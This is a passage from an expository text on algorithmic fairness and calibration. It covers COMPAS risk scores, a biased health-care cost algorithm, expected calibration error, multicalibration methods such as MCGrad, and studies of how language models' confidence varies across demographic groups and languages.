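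In criminal justice, the same risk score can also correspond to different reoffending rates for women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which run from 1 to 10 and don't take sex into account. Fewer than 50 percent of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason.

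### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A score can be well calibrated and still mislead if it predicts the wrong outcome. A well-known example is a US health-care algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health problems. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, along with their later costs and medical records.

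The score was close to calibrated for both groups as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination all contribute to this difference.

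To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, none of which included race, and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

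| Outcome the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients and somewhat better at finding sick ones. It also selected nearly twice as many Black patients. The company behind the original algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the company and the researchers changed the label to a mix of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

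Records from more Black patients would not have helped here, because the model would have learned to predict the lower costs more precisely. A calibration test against the recorded label would not have found the problem either. An auditor needs a second measure of the outcome, such as laboratory results, and has to check that measure for bias too. A count of chronic conditions, for example, includes only those a doctor has diagnosed, so it may understate illness in people who see doctors less often. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, study the general problem, in which recorded labels are wrong at different rates in different groups.

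Doctors decided whom to enroll, so they could have corrected for the bias, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Calibrated scores that ignore information

Even with the right outcome, a model can be perfectly calibrated within each group without distinguishing between the people in it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns everyone their group's average. If 80 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B repay, everyone in group A gets 0.8 and everyone in group B gets 0.6, so both calibration gaps are zero. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 would approve all of group A, including the 20 percent who will default, and refuse all of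 group B, including the 60 percent who would have repaid.

A lender could also use calibrated scores to discriminate on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and bases its scores only on zip code. Suppose 60 percent of applicants in one zip code repay. Income would separate them into a half that repays 90 percent of the time and a half that repays 30 percent of the time, but the bank ignores income and gives them all a score of 0.6. If Black and white applicants within a zip code repay equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. If Black applicants mostly live in such zip codes, the bank can refuse nearly all of them by setting a threshold of 0.7, and cite an accurate score as its reason. It gives up the profit it would have made on the half more likely to repay. American banks once discriminated in a similar way through redlining,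 which is now illegal.

Ignoring information can also favor a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a court whose model divides Black defendants into groups with a 10, 20 or 40 percent chance of reoffending but ignores the information that would distinguish among white defendants. If white defendants average 20 percent, they all get that score, and a court that detains people above 30 percent will detain some Black defendants and no white ones. The paper found no evidence that any organization had done this deliberately. But an inexperienced developer could do it by accident, and outsiders can't tell from the scores whether the missing information ever existed.

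Broad categories such as "high risk" are even easier to manipulate. If one group includes many people at extreme risk, an official can lower that group's cutoff until its "high risk" members reoffend at the same average rate as the other group's. The categories are then calibrated, but some people in the first group are labeled "high risk" at a level of risk that counts as "medium" in the other. A single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard, but *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* notes that the resulting decisions generally fail sufficiency, even if the scores are the true probabilities. For example, if approved borrowers mostly have scores of 0.95 in one group and 0.75 in another, approval implies a higher chance of repayment in the first group.

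### Recalibration and AUC

Calibration doesn't measure how well a model tells people apart, so an auditor should also measure discrimination, in the statistical sense. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a random person with the outcome a higher score than a random person without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The comparisons of malignant and benign skin lesions in earlier sections used AUC.

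Suppose a lender's model gives two scores in each group, each to half of the group's members. The lender then recalibrates group B's scores by replacing each one with the share of group B members with that score who repaid.

| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (100 people) | Group B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score (share who repaid) | 0.9 (90%) | 0.8 (60%) | 0.6 (60%) |
| Lower score (share who repaid) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.6 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) |
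| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Approved at a threshold of 0.7 | 500 | 50 | 0 |

Recalibration makes group B's scores match its actual repayment rates but doesn't make them more informative. The same people still have the higher score, so the AUC stays at 0.55. The lender now refuses everyone in group B, although 55 of them would repay. It had been losing money on its 50 loans to the group at this threshold, so it avoids that loss and 20 people avoid defaulting, but 30 people who would have repaid no longer get loans.

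Those borrowers need a model that can identify them. In *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) call a new calibrated score a refinement of an old one if it subdivides people who had the same old score and their new scores average to the old one. Suppose records of rent payments divide the 50 people in group B with a score of 0.6 into 25 with a 90 percent chance of repaying and 25 with a 30 percent chance. The average is still 0.6, but the lender can now approve the first 25. Garg and colleagues prove that if the lender approves the same number of people overall, a refinement never reduces the share of repayers who are approved or increases the share of defaulters who are.

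AUC can't replace a calibration check, since it did not change when group B's scores became calibrated. It also depends on how much people in a group really differ in risk, so a group whose members all have similar risks will have a low AUC under any model. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it a reasonable but imperfect summary. To show why it is needed, they gradually merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants in the COMPAS data and gave them their average score. The scores stayed calibrated, but the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57. At that point the false positive rate also matched that of white defendants, so a score barely better than guessing would have passed tests for both calibration and equal false positive rates.

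A representation gap can produce the same kind of score. When a model has few examples from a group, many training methods pull its predictions for that group toward an average. Those predictions may be well calibrated but nearly useless. Garg and colleagues mention scarce or poor training data as one way a model can lose information about a minority. The other possibility is that the group's outcomes are inherently harder to predict, and they warn that it may be impossible to tell which explanation is right. A learning curve that tracks the group's AUC can partly answer this.

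## Measuring and correcting calibration for small, overlapping or unlabelled groups

The calibration gap describes a whole population, but an auditor has only a sample, and usually estimates the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). The auditor sorts people into bins by score, often ten bins of width 0.1, and calculates the absolute difference between the average score in each bin and the share of people in it who had the outcome. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of people in each bin.

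### Why small groups look worse than they are

Because the ECE averages distances, chance errors in different bins add up instead of canceling. Suppose a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, so each person who has it has a 50 percent chance of repaying. If five people have that score, the share who repay is always at least 0.1 away from it, because five is an odd number, and is 0.19 away on average. If 500 people have it, the average distance is only 0.018.

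The same thing happens when people's scores differ. The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model when a group's members are spread evenly over ten bins.

| People in the group | People in each bin | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

An auditor who compared a group of 100 with a group of 10,000 would find an ECE ten times as high in the smaller group, even though the model is equally well calibrated for both. Reporting only the worst of many groups exaggerates the problem further, because the worst result often comes from a small group whose ECE is high by chance.

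A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data too. Older women made up 25 of the 1,000 records in the lender's data from the section on coverage. If the lender tests its model on 200 more people from the same source, it can expect about five older women, too few to tell a perfect model from a bad one. A test set may contain no members of a very rare group. If one person in 10,000 belongs to the group, a test set of 5,000 people has a 61 percent chance of including none.

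ECE can also jump when the scores barely change, and more data does not fix this. Suppose half of a group always repays, the other half never does, and everyone has a score of 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated. If the model instead gives the repayers 0.501 and the others 0.499, the two halves fall into different bins and the ECE rises to almost 0.5. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, by Derhake, Devic and colleagues, discusses an alternative that avoids such jumps, the smallest average change in the scores that would make them calibrated. In this example it is 0.001. A model with a high ECE can therefore be close to calibrated, although a low ECE does mean that a model is close.

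### Telling miscalibration from chance

The simplest precaution is to put an interval around each observed share. In the previous section, 55 of the 100 borrowers in group B with a score of 0.7 repaid. The usual 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 65 percent, which excludes the predicted 70 percent. If only 20 borrowers had that score and 11 repaid, the share would still be 55 percent, but the interval would run from about 33 to 77 percent, and the auditor could not rule out that the score was correct.

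Smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over people with similar scores, so a small change in a score can't move anyone across a bin boundary. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) recommends it and shows that the choice of measure can change an auditor's conclusion. In one of its tests, correcting a decision tree's scores reduced the worst group's ordinary ECE from 0.26 to 0.16, but its smoothed ECE only from 0.17 to 0.16. The two measures mostly agreed in large groups. Smoothed ECE has no settings for the auditor to choose, but it does not remove sampling noise.

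Comparing groups is fairer when the samples are the same size. If the smaller group has 100 people, the auditor can repeatedly draw 100 people at random from the larger group and calculate the ECE each time. If the average is also about 0.10, an ECE of 0.10 in the smaller group is not evidence of a disparity.

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal test that compares the observed error with what chance would produce and needs no bins. The auditor sorts the group's members by score and finds the run of consecutive members whose total score differs most from their number of actual outcomes. The error is that difference divided by the size of the group. The strength of the evidence is the error divided by σ, the standard deviation that the group's average outcome would have if every score were right. In large samples, a perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of about 1.6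 on average, so only a clearly higher ratio suggests a problem. If the 100 borrowers in group B count as one run, the error is 0.15, σ is 0.046 and the ratio is 3.3. With 20 borrowers and the same error, the ratio is 1.5.

The ratio measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how much harm it causes. A group of 100,000 people whose scores are all 0.52 when they should be 0.50 has a ratio of about 13, so ranking by this ratio would put it far above the 20 borrowers, whose scores are 0.15 too high. A small group can pass the test and still have a large gap. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level on a perfectly calibrated model, at least one group will fail with a probability of 64 percent.

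All these methods help an auditor avoid false conclusions, but only more test records can show how well calibrated a model is for a small group. Near a score of 0.5, the auditor needs about 100 people to estimate the share who have the predicted outcome to within 10 percentage points, and needs that many at each score level of interest.

### Calibration in many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which means approximate calibration in each group on a list, where groups may overlap. A model is α-multicalibrated if, in each group, the average chance of the outcome among members with the same score is within α of that score. The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group's members, because some scores are too rare to check.

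The choice of list matters. Suppose a lender gives everyone a score of 0.7, and the four groups below are equally large.

| Share who repay | Under 60 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 80% |
| Women | 80% | 60% |

Women, men, younger people and older people each repay 70 percent of the time overall. The scores are calibrated for all four groups but are 0.10 too high for older women. An audit finds this error only if it checks older women as a separate group, just as a coverage audit has to count combinations of attributes.

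The list can also include groups that nobody regards as sensitive, such as every combination of four recorded facts. This makes it harder to discriminate by ignoring information. The bank in the previous section ignored income and gave everyone in a zip code the same score. If the list includes higher-income people in that zip code as a group, those scores fail the calibration test for that group.

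No useful model can be calibrated in every conceivable group. Hansen and colleagues point out that one could always define a group as the people a model got wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that are reasonably large and that a simple rule can identify from the recorded facts.

One natural measure of how far a model is from multicalibration is the smallest change in its scores that would make it multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues construct a case in which this distance is 0 for one set of true probabilities and at least 0.3 after an arbitrarily small change in one of them. No finite sample can distinguish the two situations, so nobody could audit the measure. They propose a smoothed version that can be estimated from a sample.

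### Finding an error, shifting the scores and repeating

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm for correcting a model. It searches for a group and a score level where the score differs from the observed share by more than a chosen tolerance, then shifts those people's scores to match the observed share. It repeats this until it finds no difference above the tolerance.

Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a score of 0.7: 500 younger men, 200 older men, 200 younger women and 100 older women. Older women repay 40 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent. The list contains only two groups, women and people 60 or over, and the tolerance is 0.05. Both repay 60 percent of the time, so the algorithm can start with either.

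| Step | People whose scores shift | Share who repay | Old score | New score | Fall in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All women | 60% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 2 | People 60 or over with a score of 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 3 | Women with a score of 0.6 | 70% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.002 |

The first step makes the scores right for women on average but wrong for both younger and older women. After that step, the only older people with a score of 0.6 are the older women, so the second step gives them the right score. The third step returns the younger women to 0.7. The algorithm thus corrects the scores of older women even though they aren't on its list of groups. This doesn't always happen. With the repayment rates in the earlier table, the algorithm would find nothing to correct.

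The last column shows why the process has to end. Moving the scores of a fraction m of the population by a distance d, to the true average, reduces the average squared error by m × d². In the first step, the reduction is 0.3 × 0.1², or 0.003. Suppose the tolerance is α, every group on the list makes up at least a fraction γ of the population, and the algorithm ignores any score level with fewer than a fraction α² of a group's members. Each correction then reduces the error by at least α² × α²γ. Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be at most about 1/(α⁴γ) corrections. For a tolerance of 0.1 and groups as small as 1 percent of the population, this limit is a million, though the example needed only three.

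The corrections therefore also make the scores more accurate overall, provided the observed shares are close to the true ones, which they may not be in a small sample.

### How many examples it takes

Each correction relies on an average over people who are in one group and have one score, which may be only a few records. The algorithm also uses the same data repeatedly, and each step determines which averages it examines next. It can therefore end up correcting chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding a little random noise to the averages, a technique from research on data privacy. The number of examples that they prove sufficient is proportional to

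log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound on the amount of data needed by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. For a tolerance of 0.1 and groups as small as 1 percent, the bound is more than 300 million times the logarithm, leaving out a constant. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many real problems should need far less data.

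Later methods need fewer examples, and *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how far that number can fall. It measures a group's error as its ECE multiplied by the group's share of the population. About 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient to keep this error below ε in every group, ignoring logarithmic factors. Calibration for the population as a whole takes only about 1/ε², because a model can give everyone the same score, which requires estimating only one average. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration.

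The proof uses a hard case with roughly 1/ε kinds of people, whose chances of the outcome rise in small steps from one kind to the next. The groups overlap so that a model can be multicalibrated only if it predicts well for nearly every kind. Estimating one probability to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so doing this for 1/ε kinds takes about 1/ε³.

This result applies when the list of groups grows as the target error shrinks. For a short, fixed list, on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough, because the developer can estimate one average for each combination of memberships. But ten groups can have up to 1,024 combinations, so the constant can be large. Because the error is weighted by group size, keeping the ECE below 0.1 for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population requires an ε of 0.001, and 1/ε³ is then a billion.

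Until recently, the methods that achieved this rate chose scores partly at random, so two identical applicants could get different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that the randomness is unnecessary. Fixing each random choice in advance would not work for common kinds of people. Suppose half of all applicants are identical and never repay, and the other half are identical and always do. If the first half get a score of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and the second half get the reverse, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But if everyone in each half gets the same one of these two scores, the ECE is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth's method first narrows the range of allowed scores for kinds of people that appear often in the data, then fixes each choice in advance.

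### When ordinary training was enough

Hansen and colleagues tested how much of this correction real models need. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, including census records, mortgage applications, online comments and images of tissue. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, all larger than 0.5 percent of the data. They compared the corrected models with models that had only ordinary training and with models given standard recalibration, which adjusts everyone's scores by the same rule. One such method, isotonic regression, replaces the scores with a rising series of steps fitted to the observed outcomes.

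The table gives results for one of the smaller datasets, a survey of about 11,000 people's medical visits. The error is the smoothed ECE of the worst group.

| Model | Error, ordinary training | Error, isotonic regression | Error, Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Hébert-Johnson algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 86.4% | 83.5% |
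| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 85.7% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 71.4% | 83.5% |

Correction helped only the last three models, whose scores are usually unreliable. The first three were already fairly well calibrated. Hansen and colleagues found much the same on most of the other tabular datasets. The exception was mortgage applications, where correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for the better models. Some of the remaining error in the table may be sampling noise, since the smallest groups could have had as few as 55 people in the whole dataset.

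The algorithm's results are identical for all six models, probably because its best settings used all the training data for the correction and none for the model. Tax and colleagues, who used the same data, report that about 17 percent of people had the outcome, so predicting that nobody has it would be correct about 83 percent of the time. The corrected scores were barely more accurate than that, and they were calibrated partly because they distinguished so little between people.

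Correction was more useful for images and text. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests, in the best case from 0.07 to 0.02, and isotonic regression reduced it in four. On a set of online comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while the more complex Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced it to 0.043. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying standard methods like isotonic regression first, because they are fast and need no tuning. A single adjustment for all groups cannot fix errors that run in opposite directions in different groups, but in these tests other groups apparently shared much of the worst group's error.

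Correction also requires holding back some records from training, because a neural network often fits its training data so closely that its scores look calibrated there, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. For a network trained on the mortgage data, the worst group's calibration was best when the researchers held back 40 percent of the training records, but accuracy was best when they held back 10 percent, with a difference in accuracy of about 2 percentage points. Reusing the training data for correction rarely helped, and on a set of credit records it often raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1.

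Dividing the data this way leaves few members of a small group for each step. If the lender holds back 40 percent of its data, it has about 15 older women left for training and 10 for correcting the scores, and it still needs others for testing.

### MCGrad at Meta

Companies have made little use of multicalibration, partly because engineers struggle to say which groups to protect, Tax and colleagues think. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of facts, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees to predict the remaining errors in a model's scores from these facts and the current score. A tree can then find, for example, that scores above 0.8 are too high for people under 30 in one country. MCGrad adjusts the scores and repeats the process with the new ones until its predictions for held-back data stop improving.

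Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. In live tests, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that fits one S-shaped curve to everyone's scores, on 24 of 27 models. Each test used the performance measure Meta had chosen for that model, so the results are good evidence that MCGrad improves models in practice but little evidence about calibration in any particular group.

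Tax and colleagues provide more direct evidence from tests on 11 public datasets. They used the ratio described above to measure the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression. They conclude that this contradicts Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression often does about as well as multicalibration.

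Dataset size helps reconcile the two studies, because a correction method can reliably detect more errors when it has more data. Several of the new datasets had over a million records, enough to give strong evidence of even a small gap. MCGrad's largest improvement, 93 percent, was on a dataset of 3.2 million people. It improved the result by only 3 percent on the medical survey of 11,000, where Hansen and colleagues found that correction did not help the better models.

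MCGrad's safeguards against fitting chance patterns also limit how well it can correct scores for small groups. By default, each adjustment a tree makes must cover at least 160 records. If a group has fewer people than that in the data, MCGrad can adjust their scores only together with other people's. Its stopping rule also uses average performance, which a small group barely affects.

*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the multicalibration error on the training data approaches zero as a method like MCGrad runs more rounds. The paper's experiments show that the method still needs to stop early to work well on new data. The paper also proves an upper limit on the error for new people. This limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of records, so halving it takes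 64 times as much data, although the actual error may fall faster.

### Groups known only through proxies

An auditor who has scores and outcomes may not know who belongs to which group. A proxy is a rule or model that guesses membership from other facts. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit the calibration error of the true group without ever seeing its members' outcomes labeled as such. If e is the share of people whom the proxy classifies wrongly, and s is the model's average squared error, then

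error in the true group ≤ error in the proxy group + the smaller of e and √(s × e)

Both errors are ECEs multiplied by the group's share of the population. Suppose the proxy is wrong for 4 percent of people, s is 0.16 and the error in the proxy group is 0.03. The smaller of 0.04 and √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08 is 0.04, so the limit is 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. If the group makes up half the population, its ECE is at most 0.07 / 0.5 = 0.14.

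The same limit is useless for a group that makes up 2 percent of people, because the group's weighted error could never exceed 0.02 even if every score were completely wrong. A low error rate for the proxy also means little, because a proxy that assigned nobody to the group would be wrong about only 2 percent of people. The method is therefore least informative for the groups most likely to be missing from the data.

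Bharti and colleagues also used the proxy groups to correct models. The correction reduced the limit for the worst group from 0.21 to 0.13 for a decision tree that predicted Californians' incomes, with race removed from the data, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for one that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Two better models for the same X-rays started at 0.11 and 0.12, and correcting them made almost no difference, which fits what Hansen and colleagues found.

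Measuring how often the proxy is wrong still requires a separate dataset, drawn from the same population, with true group labels. Guessing people's race or sex also risks violating their privacy. Bharti and colleagues argue that developers should use proxies only to assess and promote fairness, and only after consulting policymakers and others with a stake in the decision.

### What correction can learn about a scarce group

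Correcting scores can supply some of the information that a representation gap leaves out, but this requires labeled examples from the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer no meaningful guarantee for a group to which a lender has made few loans.

Correcting scores with very few examples can even make them worse. Suppose group B's true repayment rate at a score of 0.7 is 55 percent, so the score has a squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225. If the lender replaces the score with the share who repaid among n group B borrowers with that score, the expected squared error is 0.55 × 0.45 / n. With 10 borrowers that is about 0.025, slightly more than the original error. The correction helps on average only with 12 or more borrowers. Shifting the score only part of the way toward the observed share would be safer, but would leave part of the error in place.

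With enough examples, how much the correction improves the model's predictions depends on how the group differs. If a lender's model is wrong only about group B's overall level of repayment, shifting all of the group's scores by the same amount fixes the error. But if income predicts repayment differently in group B, that shift leaves the borrowers in the same order, so it doesn't help the lender predict which of them will repay. The lender would need separate corrections for group B's richer and poorer members, and enough examples of each.

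As the corrections become more detailed, they become a form of further training. MCGrad made 24 of the 27 models at Meta better at identifying people with the outcome. Platt scaling can't do this because it keeps everyone in the same order. MCGrad's gains came from patterns in existing records that the original models had missed. A lender with only 25 older women in its data has few such patterns to find, and it could have used every record it spends on correcting their scores to train the model instead.

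## Language models' confidence across groups

A lender's model gives each applicant a score, but a language model writes text. To check its calibration, an auditor first has to decide what to count as its confidence. There are three common choices:

- Token probability is the probability the model assigns to its own words as it writes them. For a multiple-choice question, it can be the probability of the letter the model picks.
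- Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90 percent".
- Agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question several times with some randomness.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret as confidence in longer answers. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" even if it assigns high probability to the diagnosis overall. Measures of agreement can avoid this by grouping answers by meaning before counting them.

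Any of these scores can look good without containing any information about the answer itself. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that reflected only how hard each question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

A user might ask a language model about a group (for example, how a drug affects pregnant women), mention a group that has nothing to do with the answer, or write in a group's own language or dialect. The model's confidence can be reliable in one of these situations and unreliable in another. A shortage of training text could easily explain why confidence is unreliable for questions about a group or in its language, but it is a less obvious explanation when an irrelevant mention of a group makes confidence unreliable.

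### One added sentence about a patient

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested the effect of such mentions on nine models. They used 2,364 multiple-choice questions about adult patients from US medical licensing exams, leaving out any that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion. They added one sentence to each question, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim". Each model answered every version ten times, and the researchers calculated its confidence from how much the ten answers agreed.

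They mainly report the Brier score, the average squared error of the confidence, so lower is better. The table gives changes from the original questions, with accuracy and ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, "heterosexual" | Accuracy, "homosexual" | Brier score, "heterosexual" | Brier score, "homosexual" | ECE, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6% | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0% | +3.7% | +1.9 |
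| Qwen3-4B | 56.8% | −1.5 | −3.4 | +1.1% | +3.2% | +1.9 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 64.2% | −1.6 | −2.4 | +8.5% | +14.1% | +3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.6% | −1.7 | −2.6 | +0.4% | +5.1% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4% | −0.3 | −1.0 | +1.6% | +6.0% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | +13.6% | +29.3% | +1.9 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | +13.5% | +32.0% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | +9.0% | +10.8% | +1.5 |
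| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.6% | +6.0% | 0.0 |

Any extra sentence might lower a model's accuracy, and the one about a heterosexual patient did so in eight of the nine models. It is therefore fairer to compare the two sentences with each other. Accuracy was lower with "homosexual" than with "heterosexual" in all nine models, typically by about one percentage point, but by 4.6 points in OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model.

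The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a higher score does not necessarily mean worse calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, while one that gives every answer 0.8 has a score of 0.16.

This matters most for GPT-5.1, the most accurate model in the study. Its Brier score rose by 6 percent with "homosexual", but its ECE stayed at 5.5 percentage points. For a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence, a fall in accuracy from 89.2 to 87.9 percent would by itself raise the Brier score by about 11 percent. So there is good evidence that GPT-5.1 made more mistakes after reading the sentence, but little evidence that its calibration worsened. The ECE rose in the other eight models.

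Testoni and Calixto also combined "homosexual" with each of three religious descriptions (Catholic, Muslim and atheist). Across all nine models, the combined drop in accuracy was larger than the sum of the separate changes in only 8 of 27 cases, although they conclude that the combined effects exceed the individual ones. In one of those 8 cases, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell by 5.6 points for a homosexual Catholic patient, compared with 2.4 and 1.1 points for the two descriptions separately. For OpenBioLLM-70B, adding a religious description made the drop smaller.

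The effect persisted when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options and had three of the models write their own answers. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis without the added sentence, but attributed it to HIV with high confidence with it. GPT-5-mini graded these answers, and a doctor agreed with 89 percent of its grades in a sample. The wording did matter, since putting the description in the patient's introduction instead of a separate sentence halved OpenBioLLM-70B's drop.

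Because each question serves as its own comparison, the study gives strong evidence that the mention caused the changes. It does not show that the models had too little training text about gay patients. The HIV example suggests a different problem, since plenty of text links gay men with HIV, and more of it could make the mistake more likely. The study also does not measure how well the models handle questions whose answers depend on a patient's sexual orientation.

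In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to answer science questions as people of different races, genders and ages. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the models stated higher confidence when playing an Asian person than a person of another race, and lower confidence when playing a woman.

### When the "right" answer is a stereotype

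The meaning of calibration depends on what counts as the right outcome, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested six open models on pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a lawyer's statement that a case "was won by him" or "by her". People had labeled each pair as showing a male or a female bias. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the pronoun it rated more likely, and the model counted as "right" if that pronoun matched the label. A model would therefore be perfectly calibrated if its confidence matched human stereotypes.

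The largest gap in the paper comes from dividing the sentences by label. On one dataset, Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.07 for sentences with a male label and 0.90 for those with a female label. This division doesn't test calibration within groups, because the label is the outcome being predicted. If 70 percent of sentences have a male label and a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 in every sentence, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But its ECE is 0.3 for sentences with a male label, where it is always right, and 0.7 for the rest, where it is always wrong. Gemma-2-9B's figures mostly reflect its strong preference for male pronouns.

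Sabir and colleagues also used 1,488 pairs of hostile or stereotyped sentences about LGBTQ people. Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.19 for gay people, 0.90 for lesbians and 0.92 for trans people. An ECE close to 1 is possible only if a model confidently disagrees with the labels nearly every time. It might do so because one word is rarer than another, so these results do not show that the model knows less about lesbians or trans people.

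Recalibration reduced the expected calibration error to about a third of its original value on one dataset. It also made the models agree with the stereotypes more often. GPT-J-6B agreed with them 77 percent of the time, up from 69 percent. Sabir and colleagues warn that recalibration does not reduce bias, and in this task it brought the models closer to human bias.

### Calibration and the amount of text in a language

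Comparisons between languages are a better test of whether missing text makes confidence less reliable, because researchers can estimate how much text each language has and ask the same factual questions in all of them. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for eight families of open models and more than 100 languages. Seven of the eight families were better calibrated in English. Llama 3, for example, had an ECE of 4.6 percent in English and an average of 23.1 percent in 14 other languages. It was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested.

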